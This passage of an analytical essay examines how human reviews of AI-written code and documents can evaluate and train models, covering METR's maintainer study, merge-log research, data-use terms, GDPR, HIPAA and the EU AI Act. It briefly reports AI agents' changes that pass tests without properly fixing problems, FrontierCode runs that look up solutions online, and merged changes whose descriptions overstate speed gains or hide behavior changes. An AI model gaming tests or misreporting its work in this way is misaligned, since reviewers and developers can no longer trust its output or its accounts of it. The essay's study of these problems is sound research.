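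METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers where each change came from. For each one, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or request revisions, gave their main reason for any request, and estimated how close the change was to being ready.

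On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their merge rates, even after METR adjusted for maintainers rejecting some good code. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so the larger gap there could be due to the project's standards or the reviewer's own.

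Maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting a change that had passed the tests: it didn't fix the problem properly, it broke other code in the project, or it worked but was badly written, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection also showed progress between models that didn't appear in the merge rates. Maintainers accepted barely more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the newer model's rejected changes had only quality problems, whereas the older model's had failed the tests.

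METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The review was somewhat artificial, too. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

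### Maintainers rejected a third of the human changes

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore reports each model's merge rate as a share of this human baseline, so a raw rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent (34/68).

The reason for dividing is easier to see with the symbols used for insurance denials, where r is the share of bad outputs that reviewers reject and s is the share of good ones. If g is the share of a model's changes that are good enough to merge, the maintainers accept

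a = g(1 − s) + (1 − g)(1 − r)

If all 47 human changes were good, 1 − s is 0.68. If the maintainers also reject every bad change, the second term is zero and g = a/0.68. The second assumption looks nearly right, because the maintainers reviewed 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems. Setting r at 96 percent instead of 100 would lower the adjusted figure from 50 to 47 percent.

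Without the adjustment, the average gap between test scores and merge rates is 35 points instead of 24. The two gaps imply an average test score of about 58 percent and a raw merge rate of about 23 percent, which the adjustment raises to about 33 percent. By these averages, maintainers would reject about six in ten test-passing changes before the adjustment and four in ten after it, so "roughly half" is a loose summary.

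The baseline is uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 54 to 80 percent, and METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. Across that interval, a raw merge rate of 34 percent could be anywhere from 63 to 43 percent of the true baseline.

For 15 of the 47 human-written changes, the reviewer disagreed with the project's earlier decision. The missing checks or changed standards may explain some of this disagreement. But the maintainers rated the average human-written change as 90 percent of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably about minor fixes. Another maintainer, or the same one on another day, might not have insisted on them.

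A single rejection is therefore fairly weak evidence that a change is bad, while an acceptance is strong evidence that it is good. Suppose a model writes 100 changes and half are good. At METR's rates, maintainers would accept 34 of the good changes and about two of the bad ones. About 94 percent of the accepted changes would be good, but a quarter of the rejected changes would be good too, so a developer who used each rejection as a training label would often penalize good code.

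This noise matters less for evaluation, because it largely averages out when a developer compares models over hundreds of changes. To judge a single change, the developer needs more reviewers. If five people each had a 68 percent chance of accepting a good change and decided independently, a majority would accept it 81 percent of the time. The gain would be smaller if most reviewers disliked the same features.

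### Results with newer models

The models and benchmark METR used are now old. OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, because of design flaws and contamination, and at first suggested SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Frontier models had gone from passing 23 percent of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to 80 percent in eight months, but OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some tests accept incomplete fixes like those METR's maintainers caught. Others reject valid solutions, which would be a problem for METR's assumption that maintainers would refuse any code that fails the tests.

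FrontierCode is the closest thing to a repeat of METR's study with newer models. It is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects and set out what a mergeable solution must do. Automatic tests check some of these criteria and a language model judges others, such as code quality. A solution that fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential scores zero.

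In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. By October the top score on the hardest 100 was 54.6 percent, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. The October score is for a revised version of the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains also gives zero to runs that unfairly look up solutions online. The two scores therefore aren't strictly comparable, but the rise is large.

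In one FrontierCode task, the model must send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program would print the same text either way, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the long ones would be split between two places. The maintainer had made it an essential criterion that all warning output go through the function.

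Writing the criteria down in advance keeps a model's score from depending on which maintainer reads its code. The criteria still reflect a maintainer's taste, though, and METR's baseline suggests that another maintainer of the same project would sometimes disagree about what to merge.

### What ordinary merge logs leave out

Maintainers decide thousands of times a day whether to merge AI-written code, and collecting these decisions costs much less than paying for reviews. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by August 2025. For 33,596 of them, from projects with more than 100 stars (user bookmarks), the dataset includes the comments, reviews and successive versions of the code.

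| | METR's study | Merge logs |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the change | Hidden from reviewers | Often visible from the account name |
| Tasks | The same problems for every model | Whatever each agent's users asked for |
| Human baseline | 47 changes | Only if researchers collect one |
| Reason for rejection | Part of the review form | Often missing |
| Chance to revise | None | Yes |

When agents have not worked on the same tasks, the choice of sample can change an agent's score greatly. Two studies that used AIDev report different acceptance rates for GitHub Copilot's agent. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports 45 percent, the lowest of the five agents. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 68 percent, but it counted only closed pull requests from projects with permissive licenses, and only those that someone other than the creator had commented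 on or reviewed.

Pooling data from different coding agents can reverse a result. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) compares pull requests with and without a line crediting a co-author. Maintainers merged 56 percent of the requests with the line and 78 percent of those without it. But OpenAI's Codex opened half of the requests, rarely added the line and had a high merge rate. When Codex's requests were excluded, the merge rate was 24 percentage points higher for requests with the line than for those without it.

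*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison with human work. In five projects, 80 percent of human pull requests were merged, compared with 41 percent of those from AI agents. Nearly all the agents' requests came from Devin. Much of the gap came from people merging their own changes without anyone else's approval, rather than from reviewers' judgments of Devin's code. Someone other than the author merged 35 percent of the human requests and 39 percent of the agents'.

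Maintainers can also treat the same code differently depending on who submits it. In the crewAI project, Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated some results. A maintainer's account posted an AI-written review, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and a colleague approved the change in seven minutes. The log doesn't show whether the reviewers distrusted Devin or gave priority to a colleague, but an AI developer who used the log to evaluate Devin would count a useful change as a failure.

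The reason for a rejection is often missing from the log, too. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 changes that agents wrote, meant to make software faster. Of the 480 rejected changes, 61 percent had no stated reason, and 37 percent were closed within a day without a human comment. It is impossible to tell from records like these whether a change was rejected for broken code or for bad style, the distinction METR made.

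Merges can be just as uninformative. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually open pull requests through their user's account, and that user also merged 81 to 95 percent of the accepted ones, depending on the agent. Two thirds of these self-merges happened within an hour, nearly all without human comment. One project owner took four minutes to merge a Codex change meant to store audio data so the program wouldn't have to recompute it. The new code never set the value it checked for, so the program kept recomputing the data.

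Estimates of how many agent pull requests go unreviewed vary widely. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4 percent have no record of human review. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which covers more popular projects, only 11 percent had no human comment. A comment isn't necessarily a review, so both figures could be right.

The code that maintainers merge may not be what the model wrote, even after a careful review. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that maintainers merged 84 percent of 567 Claude Code pull requests, but only 55 percent of the merged requests had no further changes. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) reports merge rates of about 48 percent when an agent worked alone and 82 percent when a human was recorded as both writing and committing the code. People may have improved the code, or they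 may have put effort only into contributions they already wanted. An AI developer evaluating the model should use the model's original code.

A merge also doesn't show that the code matches its description. Qi's team ran 30 of the merged changes meant to improve speed and found that 18 achieved the claimed gain, three fell short of it, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Fourteen of the 30 made undescribed changes to the program's behavior. The team chose changes that were practical to run, so these numbers aren't estimates for all merged code.

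Merge logs contain some information about quality. Qi's team showed a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of changes without the outcomes. Each pair had one merged and one rejected change by the same agent in the same project. When choosing which change it would merge, the model picked the merged one in 33 pairs, where guessing would average 20. However, the merged versions may have included fixes made during review, and the model may have seen some outcomes in training. The model tended to prefer changes that replaced existing code over those that added new mechanisms. Across projects, the project's history had a stronger influence on whether changes were merged. Projects that had seldom merged agents' earlier changes accepted 33 percent of their changes, compared with 84 percent in projects that had usually merged them. An AI developer should therefore compare models within a project, preferably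 on the same tasks.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Company rules can make these comparisons harder still. In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported on internal emails and a briefing note for a meeting of the company's retail engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Fortune's *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. This added a separate approval for AI-assisted work to Amazon's existing code review, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out.

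Amazon told Fortune that there was no such requirement, and in its own statement it called reports of new approval rules for engineers using AI tools false. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. However, the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing document and reported that someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. That supports the report that managers were worried about AI-assisted changes, but it doesn't show that the sign-off rule ever took effect.

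Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a broader measure, under which critical changes to about 335 important retail systems would face stricter review for 90 days. NDTV, citing Business Insider, says engineers needed two reviews before a change went live.

A rule requiring senior review only for AI-assisted changes would distort any comparison with human work, whether or not Amazon ever adopted it. Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes with AI and 1,000 without, and 100 in each group are faulty. Senior reviewers check the AI-assisted changes and catch 80 of the faulty ones, while ordinary reviewers check the rest and catch 50.

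| | AI-assisted | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 100 | 100 |
| Caught in review | 80 | 50 |
| Released to customers | 20 | 50 |

The two kinds of work are equally good. Because of the rule, though, AI-assisted changes would appear 60 percent more likely to be faulty if judged by the review records, and 60 percent less likely if judged by the outages.

The rule would also give engineers a reason not to mention using AI, especially when in a hurry, so some AI-assisted changes would end up in the other group. As reported, it exempted senior engineers' own AI-assisted work, so the author's seniority would also affect the results.

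A company with such a rule could still make a fair comparison by sending a random sample of its other changes through the same senior review, without telling reviewers which changes were AI-assisted. A measure like the 90-day reset would distort the comparison less. If it applies to every critical change in a system, AI-assisted and other changes there get the same number of reviews, though reviewers may still treat them differently if they know which ones are AI-assisted.

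## GitHub Copilot and the question of who may use the records

Anyone can read the merge log of a public project, but companies hold most review records privately, and an AI developer needs permission to use them. GitHub's policy for Copilot, its coding assistant, is unusually clear and depends on the user's plan. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained its models on usage data from the individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) unless the user opts out. It doesn't train on data from the Business and Enterprise plans.

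GitHub collects a nearly complete review record from individual users. It lists the prompts and code sent to the model, the suggestions the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, comments, file names and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. This data covers the input, the draft and often the final text, but rarely the reason for the user's decision.

GitHub also leaves out enterprise-owned repositories, and ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* reports that student and teacher accounts are exempt. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", but if someone uses Copilot while working in one, the snippets that Copilot processes can be used for training. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* states that the company may share the data with Microsoft, its owner, but not with outside model providers for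 their own training. Opting out stops collection only from that point on.

### Companies' records stay out

Organizations where mistakes can have serious consequences, such as banks, hospitals and government departments, are the most likely both to require review and to buy a business plan. So GitHub can learn from a hobbyist who accepts a suggestion, but not from a bank's programmer on such a plan whose every change needs a colleague's approval.

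Freelancers and people at small firms use individual plans for paid work, and some employees of large organizations probably do so without telling anyone. Employers have reason to stop them. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars the use of personal plans for the university's code unless the user has turned off training and obtained written approval in advance.

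Opting out probably skews the remaining data further. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people on individual plans write code for payments or medical devices. If half of those 200 opt out but only a tenth of the other 800 do, their share falls from 20 percent to about 12 percent (100 of 820). People who write such code may also be the ones who check suggestions most carefully.

### What the business terms allow

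OpenAI, Anthropic and Google treat business customers much as GitHub does. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company does not train on inputs or outputs from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or the API (the service through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models) unless the customer explicitly opts in. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar the company from training on customers' inputs and outputs, and class both as the customer's confidential information. Google Cloud's terms bar Google from training on a customer's data without the customer's permission or instruction.

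Anthropic's terms also make the customer responsible for deciding whether an output is fit for use, "including where human review is appropriate". The customer must warn its users to check factual claims independently. Anthropic therefore pushes its customers to review outputs while promising not to train on what they type into its products as a result of that review.

Customers can change this. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer that turns on "Development Partner Mode" allows Anthropic to train on the data the customer submits. OpenAI's API customers can opt in by, for example, giving feedback in the Playground, a page for trying out models. A deployer might agree in return for a discount, or because it wants the model to get better at the deployer's kind of work. The deployers that agree won't be typical, though, and those with the most sensitive documents will presumably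 be the last to do so.

Even if a customer opts in, the developer may not receive the corrections. If a lawyer fixes Claude's draft of a contract clause in a word processor, Anthropic would see the changes only if the customer sent the final text back. And when a company uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, Anthropic generally can't see the inputs or outputs, except with certain models that it reserves the right to review for safety.

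A deployer may not be free to give its records to a different developer either. Anthropic's customers own their outputs, but they are not allowed to use the service to train competing AI models. A preference pair made from Claude's draft and a lawyer's correction contains Claude's output, so selling it to one of Anthropic's rivals would be risky. Selling only the final text might be safer if the lawyer had rewritten most of it, but this would leave out the draft, which shows what the model got wrong.

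Companies that sell a specialized product seem to have more success using these records for training. Cursor trains on what its users accept, and Abridge has trained models on notes that clinicians corrected. Both make the software in which people correct the output, so they receive the final text as well as the draft. A general developer whose model is used in another company's software would need an agreement with that company, and probably with its customers too, to get the same records.

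### Microsoft's employees as the sample

During the year before the new policy, GitHub began training on Copilot records from Microsoft employees, which gave it workplace data without using its business customers' data. It reported "meaningful improvements, including increased acceptance rates in multiple languages", and said it would add its own employees' records.

GitHub didn't say how large the increase was or how many employees were involved, and it gave no comparison with other training data. An acceptance rate can also rise because the model makes fewer suggestions, as with Cursor's Tab model. The claim is plausible, since fresh examples of relevant work usually help, but it doesn't show how much the employees' corrections contributed.

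It's also unclear whom these employees represent. They're programmers at a very large software company with its own tools, libraries and coding conventions. They use a product that their employer sells, which could make them more forgiving than customers, or more critical. A model trained on their records could improve for them while getting worse for others, and the acceptance rate among employees wouldn't reflect that decline. In a hypothetical case, employees make 90 percent of their requests in C#, a language that Microsoft developed, and 10 percent in Fortran, an old language for scientific computing, while customers split theirs evenly between the two.

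| Share of suggestions accepted | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| C# | 40% | 44% |
| Fortran | 20% | 15% |
| All employees' requests | 38% | 41.1% |
| All customers' requests | 30% | 29.5% |

A developer that knows what its customers work on can correct for this by counting each Fortran record five times (50 percent divided by 10) and each C# record about 0.56 times (50 divided by 90). The weighted result is right for customers as long as employees accept Fortran code for the same reasons that customers do. It is also noisier, because a few Fortran records now carry half the weight. Weighting can't make up for work that employees never do. Microsoft has many programmers, lawyers and accountants, but it doesn't have hospital nurses editing discharge summaries.

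An AI developer's internal pool of code review records can be very large. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. If Anthropic's engineers review that code properly, the company has a continuous supply of drafts with corrections by skilled people, and it needs no customer's permission to use them. It can also design the review. For example, it could plant errors, send a random sample to a second reviewer or ask for a reason with each rejection, all of which would be hard to require of a customer.

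The 90 percent figure is a share of what was contributed and doesn't measure how closely anyone checked it. Anthropic's engineers mostly write software for building and serving AI models, and they know unusually well how Claude behaves. They may avoid requests they expect to fail, so the records could lack failures that a new user would run into on the first day. I expect such internal data to improve coding models more for the work AI companies do than for work on a hospital's billing system.

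### Reusing personal data in Europe

The deployer's permission isn't always enough, because review records often contain information about other people. In the EU, the main constraint is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A developer that provides a model to a company normally handles personal data on that company's instructions. If the developer trains its own models on the data, it is using the data for its own purpose and needs its own legal basis.

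A landlord's staff might correct AI-drafted replies to tenants, including one who writes about a leaking roof and mentions being behind on the rent. The landlord holds that letter to answer it, and improving a model for thousands of other companies is a different purpose. For some legal bases, the GDPR has a compatibility test for such reuse. Its factors include how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which the data was collected and how the reuse could affect the tenant.

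The developer would probably rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. GitHub names this as its basis for developing AI with data from users in the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), explains how Europe's data protection authorities should apply the three-part test for legitimate interest to AI models. The developer has to pass all three parts.

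1. **The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real.** Developing a conversational agent to assist users can qualify, so a model for drafting letters probably could too.
2. **The processing must be necessary.** If the developer could achieve the same thing without personal data, or in some less intrusive way, it fails. A developer that wants the model to write politely about repairs could probably use invented letters. It has a better case if it needs to know which mistakes occur in practice.
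3. **The tenant's interests must not outweigh the developer's.** This depends partly on what the tenant could reasonably expect.

The third part is the hardest for workplace records. A Copilot user has a GitHub account, receives notice of the policy and can opt out, but the tenant has no relationship with the developer and may not know that a model drafted the reply. According to the EDPB, mentioning AI training in a privacy policy doesn't by itself make people expect it. The board also considers whether the data would improve the service only for the person who supplied it or for all customers, and a developer's general model serves all customers.

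The developer can improve its position with safeguards beyond what the law requires. The opinion's examples include an unconditional opt-out before training starts, a delay between collecting the data and using it, and replacing real names with fake ones. An opt-out would work for the tenant's letter only if the landlord offered it, because the developer has no way to reach the tenant.

A legitimate interest isn't enough to process health data, which the GDPR prohibits unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. If the tenant's letter mentions that the damp has made a child's asthma worse, the landlord's file about roofs contains health data. The EU's highest court has held that when sensitive and ordinary data are collected together and can't be separated at the time, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

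The EDPB says that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because its parameters may retain information that someone could extract. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting a person's data out, whether by attacking the model or just by using it, is insignificant for every person in the training data. An authority could order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to delete part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible and the order would be proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. Given that risk, a developer may not think a few thousand corrected letters are worth having.

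The rules may loosen. On October 21, 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position for changing how the GDPR treats AI training. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a new article would expressly allow developers to process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its legality is disputed. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments also want to allow some use of sensitive data for training, with new safeguards, but refused to narrow the definition of personal data. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

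### Patients' and clients' secrets

The main federal law on health records in the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers hospitals, doctors, insurers and the companies that handle patient information for them. A company that runs an AI scribe may use the notes only as the law and its contract with the hospital permit. To train a product for other customers, the company generally needs either the patients' authorization or de-identified data, and the contract must allow the company to de-identify the data.

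HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify a record. The hospital or its vendor can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, most addresses and every date more specific than a year, as long as it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify the patient. Or a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, which may allow more detail to stay.

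Some corrections are just as useful after identifiers are removed. If a doctor changes "Take 50 mg daily" to "Take 5 mg daily", neither version contains an identifier, so nothing is lost. But the first method erases corrections of timing errors. Suppose the draft says that a patient stopped a blood thinner on March 3, and the doctor corrects the date to March 30, two days before an operation. Removing the dates makes the two versions identical.

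Data de-identified under HIPAA isn't necessarily anonymous under the GDPR. A note about a rare disease in a small town might contain none of the 18 identifiers HIPAA lists and still identify one person. A developer with customers in the United States and Europe can't assume that a dataset prepared for one is lawful in the other.

Other professions also have duties of confidence, which cover companies' secrets as well as personal data. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers need a client's informed consent before putting information about the case into an AI tool that learns from what it receives. It said a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. A draft merger agreement with every name removed could still reveal the deal to someone who knows the industry. Translators and surveyors face a similar problem.

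### Records that monitor the reviewer

Review records also contain information about the reviewer. A manager can see who made the two-second approvals in the same log that the AI developer uses to identify them. Managers can use the number of rejections, the size of each edit and the score on planted errors to measure an employee's performance.

Employers can often see much of this already. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to access employees' content and usage logs, and the customer is responsible for obtaining any consents. Anthropic requires businesses on its Team and Enterprise plans to tell staff that the employer can access and control the data they submit.

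European law treats these records as the reviewer's personal data, even if a code replaces the name, because the employer can match the code to a person. Consent is a weak basis for using them, since employees depend on the employer for their salary and can seldom refuse freely. In Germany, a works council also has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff behavior or performance. The deployer therefore has to justify both its own use of the records and the developer's, and the developer's use is harder to explain to staff.

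Monitoring can also spoil the data. Cigna's scorecards rewarded speed, but rewarding reviewers for finding errors would probably lead to needless edits. A reviewer with a high rejection rate may be careful, fussy or assigned the worst drafts, and one who fears that a manager will misread the rate will try to bring it closer to everyone else's.

This conflicts with the developer's need for reviewer codes and review times. As a reasonable compromise, the employer could give the developer codes that differ from its own and change every few months, and group the times into broad bands such as "under five seconds". The employer could also promise not to use scores on planted errors for discipline. Changing the codes would stop the developer from following one person's habits for long. In a team of three, a code hides very little from a colleague. Some laws require employers to keep logs of AI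 use, so the realistic choice is often who sees them.

### Learning without taking the records

A model can benefit in several ways from corrections that can't leave the company. These methods differ mostly in how much the developer learns.

**Tuning inside the customer's account.** The deployer trains its own version of the model on its own records. Anthropic's terms allow this and treat the training data as the customer's, provided the tuning is only for the customer's own use. Tuning suits house style and terminology, such as SAP's preferred translations. But, as with CIPHER's written preferences, the developer's general model doesn't improve. The deployer also has to tune again when a new model comes out, and its old corrections may fit the new model badly, as Amazon found. Secrets can still leak within the company. A law firm's tuned model might reproduce one client's terms in a document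 for that client's competitor.

Redaction software removes names and other identifying details before the records are shared. This can make a correction look like an approval. If a reviewer changes "Mrs Okafor" to "Mrs Okoro" in a draft letter, both versions become "Mrs [NAME]". Replacing each real name with its own fake one preserves the difference, but the software must use the same replacement throughout the input, draft and final text. It will still miss some identifying details that aren't names.

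The deployer can send **invented cases** instead of real ones. Someone there writes a fictional example that causes the same failure. A pharmacist, for example, could make up a prescription for 5 mg for which the model still writes "Take 50 mg daily". Anthropic's business terms allow it to use feedback that customers choose to give, and an invented case needn't contain anything confidential. Each case takes a skilled person perhaps ten minutes to write, so this method can't supply training data in bulk. For evaluation, though, a hundred such cases from people who know the work could be more useful than a large log of approvals.

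If a deployer reports only totals, such as 1,000 of 20,000 drafts rejected by reviewers, broken down by error type and model version, the developer can notice that a new version makes more dose errors. It can't use the totals to train a model or find the cause of the errors.

Totals can still reveal something about individuals when the numbers are small. If a clinic reports two rejected notes about HIV treatment in a week, its staff may be able to guess whose notes they were. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise before anyone publishes the figure. A procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

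P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε equal to 1, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with a particular record as without it, so someone who sees the published figure learns little about whether that record was included. One record changes a simple count by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. This noise is usually close to zero, and the chance that it is more than t above or below zero is e^(−εt).

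At scale 1, the noise stays within 3 of zero 95 percent of the time. The effect depends on the size of the true count:

| True number of rejections | Published figure, 95 percent of the time | Largest error within that range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 997 to 1,003 | 0.3% |
| 2 | −1 to 5 | 150% |

The noise barely alters the count of 1,000 but makes the count of 2 unreliable. About 7 percent of the time, the published figure for two rejections would be zero or less. A developer couldn't tell from that figure whether a rare and dangerous error had happened twice, five times or not at all.

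Pooling helps with rare errors. If 100 hospitals each had two such rejections and each added its own noise to the count, the noise would partly cancel out, and the sum would usually be within about 28 of the true total of 200. The developer would know that the error was real and roughly how common it was. The hospitals would all have to define the error in the same way, and getting them to agree on a definition may be harder than the mathematics.

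Protecting a person takes much more noise than protecting a single record. If one patient could account for up to 20 of the 1,000 rejections, hiding whether that patient is in the data requires noise of scale 20, which can shift the total by about 60 either way. If one reviewer could have made up to 300 of them, protecting that reviewer requires noise of scale 300, which can shift the total by about 900. The deployer could instead count at most ten rejections from each reviewer, but this would leave out most of the rejections made by the people who reject most. Publishing more figures also requires more noise. If the deployer publishes ten overlapping breakdowns of the same records, the simplest way to keep the same overall protection is to add ten times as much noise to each.

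**Federated training.** The developer sends the model to each deployer, which trains it on local records and returns only the changes to the model's parameters. The developer then averages the changes. If deployer k has n_k of the n records in total, and its training changes the parameters by Δ_k, the new model is

w_new = w + Σ (n_k / n) Δ_k

The records stay where they are, but the developer has to let its model run on other companies' computers, and firms that keep their models secret will be reluctant to do that. The developer also can't look at the records, so every hospital would have to sort grounded edits from ungrounded ones itself, a step that mattered a great deal for clinical notes. A hospital with 9,000 records also counts nine times as much as a clinic with 1,000, even if the hospital's doctors approve everything without reading it.

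The returned changes can themselves reveal something about the records, so a careful developer would combine federated training with differential privacy. In the usual method, the training software computes the adjustment gᵢ that each record calls for, shrinks any that is larger than a limit C, and adds noise in proportion to C. For a batch of B records, the update is based on

(1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

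where ‖gᵢ‖ is the size of the adjustment. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that can support a claim that a model is anonymous.

The drawback here is similar to the one for counts. A correction that thousands of reviewers make, such as cutting wordy sentences, is still easy to detect despite the noise, but one that appears in only two records is mostly lost because the method is designed to limit the influence of any single record. Records of a dose error that only two pharmacists in the country caught would be among the most valuable a developer could have, yet the model would probably learn nothing from them through differentially private training. For errors like that, a pharmacist's invented case is likely to work better.

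## The EU AI Act, Colorado and California: laws that require review and records

Contracts and privacy law mostly keep review records away from developers, but some newer laws require companies to keep evidence that a person reviewed an AI system's output, or to tell the supplier when the system goes wrong. The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving developers a legal channel for receiving what reviewers find, but it doesn't require deployers to send them ordinary corrections.

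### What a European deployer must pass on

Most of the relevant duties in the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. These include many systems for hiring, lending and deciding who gets public benefits, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. Machine translation and ordinary coding assistants are generally not high-risk under the Act.

Suppose a hotel chain uses software that ranks job applicants. The Act calls the hotel chain the deployer and the software company the provider, because the company puts the system on the market under its own name. A recruiter sees that the software ranked an experienced cook 140th, apparently because it didn't recognize a Ukrainian catering diploma, and moves the cook onto the shortlist.

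Article 12 requires the software to record events automatically. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working, but the article doesn't mention reviewers' corrections. It specifies minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people at a distance, which must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. The hotel chain's log might therefore contain the ranking but not the recruiter's change to it.

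Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of what the Act calls "automation bias". So the recruiter must be able to move the cook up, but the article doesn't require the recruiter to write down why.

Article 26 sets the deployer's duties. The hotel chain must give the oversight role to competent people and monitor the system. It must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, as the European Commission's *Article 26* summarizes. What it must tell the provider depends on what the recruiters find:

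| What the recruiters find | Must the hotel chain tell the provider? |
|---|---|
| One cook ranked too low | No |
| Reason to think the software threatens applicants' rights, for example by marking down foreign diplomas | Yes, without undue delay. It must also tell the authorities and stop using the system |
| A serious incident, such as a breach of EU anti-discrimination law | Yes, immediately |

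In the last case the provider hears before the authorities do, according to the text of Article 26(5) that Blue Note Logic reproduces.

The line between the first two rows isn't sharp. Nobody has to report one isolated correction, but 200 similar corrections could be good evidence of discrimination. The hotel chain will notice the pattern only if its software stores the corrections and someone counts them.

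Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on how the system performs, including data that deployers "may" provide. Article 26 adds that deployers must inform providers "where relevant", which is too vague to create a clear duty to share routine edits. A provider that wants these edits can ask for them in the contract, or describe how to report them in the instructions for use, which deployers have to follow. The privacy limits on reusing such records would still apply.

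### The company that made the underlying model

The software company may have built its ranking tool on a general model from OpenAI or another developer. If so, a report from the hotel chain reaches the software company but not the developer that trained the model.

The Act mostly requires information to pass from model developers to the companies that build on their models. Developers of general-purpose models must give these companies technical documentation. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and help that the provider needs to comply. Developers of the most powerful models must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office, so they have a reason to ask their customers about failures. But no article requires a company that sells hiring software to tell the model's developer that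 recruiters keep correcting how the model reads diplomas.

A deployer can also become the provider, under rules reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. If the hotel chain set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it would turn the chatbot into a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. The information it must give the provider as a deployer would then stay within the company.

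### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

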